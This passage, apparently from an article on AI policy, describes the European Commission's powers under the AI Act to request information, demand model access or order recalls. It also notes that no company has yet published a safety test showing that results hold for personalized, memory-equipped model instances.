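The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act itself. From 2 August 2026, it can request information, demand access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could, for example, ask a company how it knows that its safety results hold for personalized instances.

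As of early December 2026, no company or assessor appears to have published a test like the one described here, though confidential tests may exist. Google hasn't announced combining its Recorder system and its double-blind pilot with users' memories, and its encrypted memory layer is still only a plan.
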